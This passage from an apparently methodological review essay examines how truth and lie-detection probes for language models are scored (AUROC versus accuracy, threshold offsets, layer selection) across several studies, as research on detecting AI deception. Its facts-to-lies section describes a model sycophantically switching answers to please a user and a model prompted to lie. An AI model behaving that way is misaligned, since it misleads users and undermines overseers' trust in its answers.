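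Resampling doesn't give reliable intervals when the test set is very small. Mishra and colleagues trained and tested probes on rewritten MedMCQA questions, with only 20 facts in the test set. Llama-3-8B's AUROC on textbook prose was 0.80, with an interval from 0.61 to 0.92. When they compared rare and common diseases, the same model's AUROC on rare diseases in textbook prose was 1.00, with an interval from 1.00 to 1.00, based on only four facts. If a probe scores every true statement in a sample above every false one, it also does so in every resample, so the interval has no width. A random score would have a 1 in 70 chance of ordering four true and four false statements perfectly. Mishra and colleagues call these intervals unreliable, but they count this result as one of the four clear differences in favour of rare diseases.

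### Choosing the layer on the target

AUROC needs no threshold, but it can still be tuned on the target dataset. A researcher who tests probes from many layers and reports the highest AUROC has used the target's labels to choose the layer. With 100 true and 100 false statements, the best of 32 independent scores that carry no information about truth would have an expected AUROC of about 0.58. If the scores were correlated, the expected value would be somewhat lower.

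Mishra and colleagues measured this directly by shuffling the labels of the training statements, so that the probes could learn nothing systematic about truth, and then testing the probes as usual. AUROC averaged 0.49 over all layers. At the best layer for each model and style, it averaged 0.56 and reached 0.62 at most, so the floor for their best-layer results should be about 0.56. A paper that selects layers needs both shuffled labels and a wording-only classifier, because the first corrects for layer selection and the second for cues in the wording.

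The rule for choosing the layer also affects the measured loss. The average loss of AUROC in the new styles was 0.095 with a separate best layer for each style, and 0.080 with one layer per model, chosen for the best average over all four styles. The loss was smaller because the textbook AUROC fell further than the others, not because transfer improved, since no AUROC can be higher with one layer per model than with the best layer for each style. For a user who has no labels in the new style, the relevant figure is the loss of 0.16 with the layer chosen on textbook prose alone, which should be reported alongside the AUROCs themselves.

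Layer selection can even create an effect. Using a fixed layer, Mishra and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.56 on MedMCQA both before and after Claude reformatted the questions. With a separate layer for each dataset, the AUROC was 0.50 before and 0.59 after, which would suggest that format matters. The 0.50 is oddly below the fixed layer's 0.56. The best layer for a set of statements can't score below a fixed layer on those same statements, so the selection presumably used different ones. They base their conclusion on the fixed layer.

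A researcher can avoid the problem by choosing the layer without using transfer results. Marks and Tegmark used patching experiments to choose the last layer at which copying the activation at the end of the statement strongly changed the model's answer, which was layer 15 in the 13B model. The same caution applies to the token, prompt and training method, which can each be chosen using the source dataset or datasets that play no part in the test.

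### What a transfer table needs

For each pair of source and target datasets, readers need:

- the numbers of true statements, false statements and separate facts in the target
- the true-positive and true-negative rates at the source threshold, from which they can calculate accuracy and balanced accuracy
- AUROC for each target separately, including values below 0.5
- balanced accuracy after recalibration, with the rule for setting the threshold and the number of target labels it used
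- the same figures for the probe on held-out source statements, and for a probe trained on the target
- the result of a wording-only classifier trained on the source, in the same metric
- intervals from resampling facts, or whatever unit the statements share
- the rule for choosing the layer, and the result at a layer chosen without target labels

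## How much of the dispute over transfer comes from the choice of metric?

Researchers have disagreed about transfer to negated statements since *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) found that most of its probes, trained on affirmative statements, did worse than chance on negated ones. Marks and Tegmark then reported probes that classified negated Spanish translations almost perfectly, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* concluded that transfer across negation depends more on the language model than on the probe. The three papers score their probes differently, but the worst failures would count as failures under any of their measures. The choice of metric matters most for results slightly above chance, which count as failure in one paper and success in another.

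### Probes that fail on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes, which are small neural networks, for LLaMA-30B, a Meta model with 60 layers. They used the activation at the token before the full stop, since early tests had shown little difference between that token and the full stop itself. For each topic and layer, they trained ten probes on the other topics and reported the accuracy of the best one.

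They then negated some of the statements about scientific facts and companies, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They trained one group of probes only on affirmative statements about other topics. They trained a second group on every affirmative dataset, including the affirmative versions of the test statements, plus the negated statements about whichever of the two topics was not being tested. "Mixed training" in the table refers to this second group.

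| Layer | Facts | Negated facts, affirmative training | Negated facts, mixed training | Companies | Negated companies, affirmative training | Negated companies, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52nd | 0.810 | 0.373 | 0.601 | 0.742 | 0.431 | 0.596 |
| 56th | 0.821 | 0.373 | 0.568 | 0.766 | 0.460 | 0.629 |
| Last | 0.826 | 0.408 | 0.526 | 0.722 | 0.555 | 0.567 |

These are accuracies, and about half the statements in each negated set are true. After training on affirmative statements, five of the six results on negated statements are below 0.5.

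The class mix can't explain the accuracy of 0.373 on negated facts. For a probe with a balanced accuracy of 0.5 to score that low, at most 37% or at least 63% of the statements would have to be true. An offset can't explain it either when the classes are about equal in size. The probes must therefore have ranked the negated facts partly backwards, whichever threshold Levinstein and Herrmann used. If the threshold was midway between the classes, an accuracy of 0.373 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.32. If it was anywhere else, the AUROC must have been even lower, because a misplaced threshold moves a reversed probe's accuracy up towards 0.5.

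The results for companies are less clear. With 550 negated statements, the standard error is about 0.02, so the score of 0.431 is about three standard errors below 0.5, but the score of 0.460 is less than two below. A probe that gave nearly every statement the same answer could also score 0.46 if 46% or 54% of the statements were true.

The last layer's accuracy of 0.555 on negated statements is consistent with very different AUROCs. The same layer reached 0.722 on affirmative statements about companies, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.80. If it ranked the negated statements equally well, a threshold offset of 1.8 standard deviations would reduce accuracy to 0.555. If there was no offset, the AUROC was only about 0.58.

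Levinstein and Herrmann give special weight to the results from mixed training, where accuracy was 0.53 to 0.63. They call this surprisingly poor and conclude that the original probes had probably learned some feature other than truth. But the metric matters most for these results. All six accuracies are above 0.5, so an offset could be hiding a much better ranking.

An offset is plausible here because the probes trained on very few negated sentences. The affirmative datasets contain about 16,000 statements, 10,000 of them about capital cities, and the negated statements about companies add only 550, so errors on negated sentences contributed little to the training loss. Mixed training also has the overlap Garg found between cities and neg_cities, which penalises a probe for memorising its training statements. The reversal after training on affirmative statements is better evidence against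 the probes, because that training included no version of the test statements.

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without truth labels. The training loss is low when the probe's outputs for a statement and its negation add up to about 1 and the smaller output is close to 0. The probes met both conditions almost perfectly, but their accuracy was between 0.50 and 0.57. In the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for affirmative statements and 0.035 for negated ones. The probe had learned to detect negation, and a probe that does this meets both conditions as well as one that detects truth.

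In terms of thresholds, this is a very large offset between the two polarities. If half the statements of each polarity are true, a probe that labels every affirmative statement true and every negated one false has an accuracy of exactly 0.5, even if it ranks the statements within each polarity perfectly. Computing AUROC separately for each polarity would have shown whether the scores also contained information about truth.

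Levinstein and Herrmann tried to remove the difference between polarities by subtracting each group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This would have given both groups the same average score with a linear probe. But the probes behind these figures have a hidden layer of 100 units, so they can use other differences between the groups, such as the shape of their distributions.

### Where Marks and Tegmark agree with them

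Marks and Tegmark's results seem to refute Levinstein and Herrmann's only if we compare probes trained on different datasets. Their near-perfect results on negated Spanish translations came from probes trained on both cities and neg_cities. When trained on cities alone, the 70B probe scored 0.37 on neg_cities, almost exactly what Levinstein and Herrmann found on negated facts, although the 13B probe did better.

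Marks and Tegmark centre their activations, but this is unlikely to be the main reason for their better results. In the normal model, centring a balanced target dataset can raise an accuracy that is above 0.5. It can't correct a reversed ranking, and if an offset had been masking part of the reversal, centring would lower accuracy further. Centring might have raised Levinstein and Herrmann's results for mixed training considerably, but left their results on negated facts after affirmative training at 0.37 or 0.41, or lowered them.

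The datasets differ too. Marks and Tegmark use short sentences from fixed templates and consider the statements in the earlier studies confusing. Levinstein and Herrmann note that one statement in the scientific facts collection, that humans have five senses, is not clearly true. Ambiguous statements lower accuracy on any set, but they can't account for the drop from 0.82 to 0.37 when "not" is added.

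An earlier version of Marks and Tegmark's paper, which studied LLaMA-13B, also suggests that data matter more than the method. After training on cities and neg_cities, average accuracy over the test sets was 0.86 for mass-mean, 0.84 for contrast-consistent search and 0.73 for logistic regression. Contrast-consistent search, which had mostly detected negation in Levinstein and Herrmann's experiments, did nearly as well as mass-mean, the best supervised method.

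### Is the model to blame, or the probe?

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* tests negation with AUROC, so a misplaced threshold can't affect its results. It covers eight Llama models and four kinds of probe: logistic regression, mass-mean, a small neural network, and a linear support vector machine. For each of six topics, it trains the probes on affirmative statements and tests them on the negations of those statements, counting an AUROC above 0.5 as success.

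| Models | Topics with successful transfer, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 |

More capable models had more successes, and from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards the four kinds of probe differed very little. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* therefore attributes the failures more to the models than to the probes, and disputes Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion on this ground.

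The trend supports that view, but the standard for success is so low that the counts are hard to interpret. As a control, the paper gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights, then trained and tested probes on statements about animals. AUROC was 0.50 for logistic regression, 0.52 for the neural network, 0.58 for mass-mean and 0.50 for the support vector machine, compared with 1.0 for all four with the trained weights. Under the same rule, the neural network and mass-mean probes would have counted as successes in the control, even though the model had learned nothing.

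The choice of layer also favours success. The paper picks the layer with the highest ratio of variance between the classes to variance within them, calculated on affirmative and negated statements, conjunctions and disjunctions. Because the calculation includes the negated test statements, it helps select a layer where negation causes few problems. This makes the complete failure with Llama-2-7B more convincing and the successes slightly less so.

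The training data are a third possible cause. On Bürger and colleagues' account of polarity, a probe trained only on affirmative statements can miss a general truth direction, so its failure doesn't show that the model lacks one. The general direction might be more prominent in more capable models, so that the same limited training finds it more often. This would explain the trend with model size even if the smaller models also have that direction.

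### Applying one paper's rule to another's results

The next table uses the normal model to convert the published accuracies into AUROCs. Because the threshold may have been misplaced, an accuracy below 0.5 gives an upper bound on the AUROC, and an accuracy above 0.5 gives a lower bound.

| Source → target | Accuracy | AUROC in the normal model | AUROC above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levinstein and Herrmann: affirmative → negated facts | 0.37 to 0.41 | At most 0.32 to 0.37 | No |
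| Levinstein and Herrmann: affirmative → negated companies, 52nd and 56th layers | 0.43 and 0.46 | At most 0.40 and 0.44 | No |
| Levinstein and Herrmann: affirmative → negated companies, last layer | 0.56 | At least 0.58 | Yes |
| Levinstein and Herrmann: mixed → negated facts and companies | 0.53 to 0.63 | At least 0.54 to 0.68 | Yes |
| Marks and Tegmark: cities → neg_cities, 13B | 0.75 | At least 0.83 | Yes |
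| Marks and Tegmark: cities → neg_cities, 70B | 0.37 | At most 0.32 | No |
| Marks and Tegmark: cities + neg_cities → neg_sp_en_trans, 13B and 70B | 0.96 and 0.99 | At least 0.99 | Yes |

All six results that Levinstein and Herrmann called surprisingly poor would count as successful transfer under the rule in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. Conversely, a probe that the rule counts as successful with an AUROC of 0.55 can have an accuracy of at most 0.54 on balanced data, which Levinstein and Herrmann would hardly accept as evidence of a truth direction. The disagreement about these middling results is partly about what to call them, and publishing both AUROC and accuracy would settle most of it.

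Three failures remain whichever metric we use: Levinstein and Herrmann's probes on negated facts, Marks and Tegmark's 70B probe trained on cities and tested on neg_cities, and the probes on Llama-2-7B for all six topics. In all three, the probes were trained only on affirmative statements.

### Transfer from facts to lies

The choice of metric explains much less of the dispute over different kinds of truth and lying. Ying and colleagues used AUROC for their main transfer tests on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They tested five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. The first four have about 1,200 statements each, half of them true, and the ethical set has 4,000 examples. Probes trained on any one type transferred well to the others. AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, although probes trained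 on those datasets exceeded 0.95 on held-out examples from them.

A shifted threshold can't cause this, and resetting the threshold would help very little. The choice of layer may contribute, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. Ying and colleagues chose layer 33 for its transfer results among the five types of truth, and that choice favours those types over the two kinds of lying.

The labels are another problem, because the two lying datasets don't define honesty as factual accuracy. For sycophantic lying, Ying and colleagues first asked the model science and mathematics questions from MMLU. They then repeated each question with a biography of a user who claims expertise and prefers a particular answer. An example counts as a lie if the model switches from its original answer to the user's. They paired each lie with a case in which the user had the same biography but preferred a different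 answer, and the model kept its original one. The original answer may be factually wrong, so a perfect detector of factual truth would not necessarily detect these lies perfectly.

For expectation-inverted lying, the model receives an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person, followed by a true or false statement. The user expects falsehoods, so the true statements count as lies. On this dataset, a probe that detected factual truth regardless of the prompt would have an AUROC near 0, while one that detected whether the model was meeting the user's expectations would have an AUROC near 1. An AUROC of 0.55 could therefore mean that the probe's direction contains no relevant information, or that the prompt changed the scores of only some statements.

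The same reversal of labels helps explain the AUROC of 0.28 in the opposite direction. Ying and colleagues tested that probe on ordinary true and false statements after it was trained on expectation-inverted lying, where false statements count as honest. If we label both datasets by factual truth, the AUROC becomes 0.72. Some information about facts carries over, and whether we call the result a reversal or a partial success depends on the definition of a lie.

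Training on all the datasets together gave good results on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that some directions are shared by all domains, and that probes trained on one domain fail to find them. This is a good argument against inferring from poor transfer that no shared direction exists. But joint training doesn't test transfer, because the probe has labels from every domain. Even if the model represented truth separately in each domain, along directions at right angles to each other, the sum of those directions could still separate true from false in every domain. Training on all but one kind of lying, then testing on that one, would be a stronger test.

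Their search for directions that work in only one domain uses accuracy instead of AUROC. They first removed several general directions from the activations one at a time, finding each by training a probe on all domains. They then trained probes on single domains. Accuracy stayed high in the training domain and fell towards 0.5 in the others. If the thresholds came from the training domain, an offset in probe scores between domains could produce the same pattern, so the case for purely domain-specific directions would be stronger with AUROCs.

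The geometry of the probes does explain the pattern of AUROCs. Ying and colleagues compared each probe's direction w_A with the direction w_B of a probe trained on the target, using

w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)]

where Σ is the covariance of the target's activations. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target, so it gives little weight to features that barely vary there. It accounted for 98% of the variance in AUROC across pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine between the directions. An offset changes neither this correlation nor AUROC, so the near-perfect fit confirms that the directions caused the poor transfer but can't tell us how well any threshold would have worked.

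Comparisons of models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, support the view that the language model matters. Probes trained on the four non-ethical types of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying with the base versions of the 70B and 8B Llama models. With the chat versions, it fell to 0.62 for the 70B model and 0.59 for the 8B. Under the normal model of probe scores, these drops correspond to a fall in the best accuracy on balanced data from about 0.67 to 0.59 and 0.56.

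*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* reports that true and false statements also become harder to separate as they look less like familiar text, a change that doesn't involve lying. Ying and colleagues studied a different change to the data, but both results would remain if every paper on transfer used the same metric.

### The case for caring about directions

Researchers who want to understand a model have good reason to ignore thresholds. A probe's threshold is added by the researcher, and the best place for it depends largely on the statements' topic and wording rather than their truth. In the earlier version of their paper, Marks and Tegmark report that many of their training sets did not determine the best bias, the term that sets the threshold, and they leave finding one that generalises to future work. If the data can't determine the bias, the errors it causes are weak evidence about how the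 model represents truth.

Experiments that change a model's activations can also test a direction without a threshold. Marks and Tegmark showed LLaMA-13B five Spanish translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new, unlabelled one. They then added a multiple of a probe's direction to the activations at the end of the new statement. For false statements, the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE averaged −0.45 without this addition. Adding the mass-mean direction from the cities dataset raised it to 0.25, and adding the one from cities and neg_cities together raised it to 0.43.

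Subtracting the second direction from true statements had an even larger effect. The model went from answering TRUE with 77% probability to answering FALSE with 89% probability. A direction learned from sentences about cities changed the model's answers about Spanish, an effect that transfer accuracy alone can't show.

The changes were large, however. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it once would move the average false statement to the average true one, as measured by the probe. For the direction from cities and neg_cities, they used 15 times this amount to make false statements look true and 9 times to make true ones look false, choosing the multiples that had the greatest effect on the test statements. A mass-mean direction learned from likely and unlikely text raised the difference for false statements to 0.23, nearly as much as the direction from cities, but had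 much less effect on true statements.

By contrast, Ying and colleagues found in similar experiments that domain-specific directions increased the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, but the domain-general direction slightly reduced performance. They suggest that the model may encode general truth directions without using them to produce truthful answers. A direction that transfers perfectly by AUROC could therefore be less useful for understanding the model than one that doesn't transfer.

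Thresholds can also matter for the model's own computation, not just for the researcher, because the model processes one statement at a time and has no access to a dataset's average activation. If its later layers produced "TRUE" whenever the activation's component along w exceeded a fixed value, an offset would cause the same errors in the model's answers as in the probe's. So if the model answers correctly on both datasets despite a large offset, its later layers can't be using the direction this way. They may combine it with other features, as TTPD does when it corrects for polarity. Offsets are therefore evidence about how a model could use a direction, which is relevant even to researchers with no interest in lie detectors.

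### The case for demanding a working detector

For Levinstein and Herrmann, the purpose of a probe is to judge statements whose truth we don't already know. Someone using a probe this way may have a single answer from a model, with no labelled examples of the same kind and no idea how often the model is right. AUROC compares each statement with others from the same dataset, but this user has no others. An AUROC of 1.0 would have badly misled a user who relied on it to trust Bürger and colleagues' classifier, which ranked every true city sentence above every false one but still accepted about 27% of the false ones.

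A practical test in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* shows how a fixed threshold can limit a probe's performance. Llama-3.1-8B generated 20 answers to each of a set of TriviaQA questions, and 55.3% of the answers were correct. A support vector machine trained on simple factual statements then selected the answers with an estimated probability of truth above 0.5. These made up 80.3% of all the answers, and 64.1% of them were correct. The paper presents this as evidence that probes can filter out false answers.

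These three percentages determine the probe's error rates. It accepted 93% of the correct answers and rejected only 35% of the incorrect ones, so its balanced accuracy was 0.64. In the normal model, these rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.78 and an upward offset of 0.9 standard deviations. The next table shows what a threshold midway between the two classes would have achieved.

| | Threshold at 0.5 | Threshold midway between the classes |
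|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 93% | 71% |
| Incorrect answers rejected | 35% | 71% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 64% | 75% |

The direction transfers reasonably well from plain statements to trivia answers, but the filter raises the share of correct answers by only 9 percentage points. A stricter threshold would have raised it by about 20 points but discarded more correct answers, so the better choice depends on the user's priorities. AUROC alone would not have shown that the filter lets through nearly two thirds of the wrong answers.

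The usual reply is that a bad threshold is easy to fix, unlike a bad direction, but this assumes that someone can label a few examples of the new kind. Ben-Ami and colleagues needed only eight labelled videos to correct most of the threshold error in their detector. A paper that reports only source-threshold accuracy might therefore lead readers to abandon a direction that just needs a new threshold. But labels may not exist for questions beyond human expertise, or for lies that no one has yet caught.

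A single activation contains some information about the kind of statement it represents, including its polarity and probably its topic. A classifier could use this information to adjust its threshold without a dataset mean, which weakens the claim that judging single statements requires one threshold for all of them. But this works only for differences that the training data cover, which may be why TTPD's correction for polarity did not prevent its errors on the city sentences.

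### Passing both tests without detecting truth

Levinstein and Herrmann also raise an objection that applies whichever metric is used. Researchers have to train and test probes on statements they can label with confidence. On these statements, many other properties coincide with truth, such as being true and easy to check, or being what most people believe. A probe that detected one of these properties would have a high AUROC and a well-placed threshold on every available dataset, but would fail on the disputed or unknown statements that people want a detector for.

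They illustrate a further gap with the example of a man who forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. His forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are not what the uncle believes. Similarly, a probe can extract accurate labels from information that the model uses in some other way or doesn't use at all.

Levinstein and Herrmann adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must contain information about the property, the model must use the pattern to do its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. Accuracy and AUROC provide evidence only about the first condition. Adding a direction to the activations can test the second, but the results of Marks and Tegmark and of Ying and colleagues support different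 conclusions about it.
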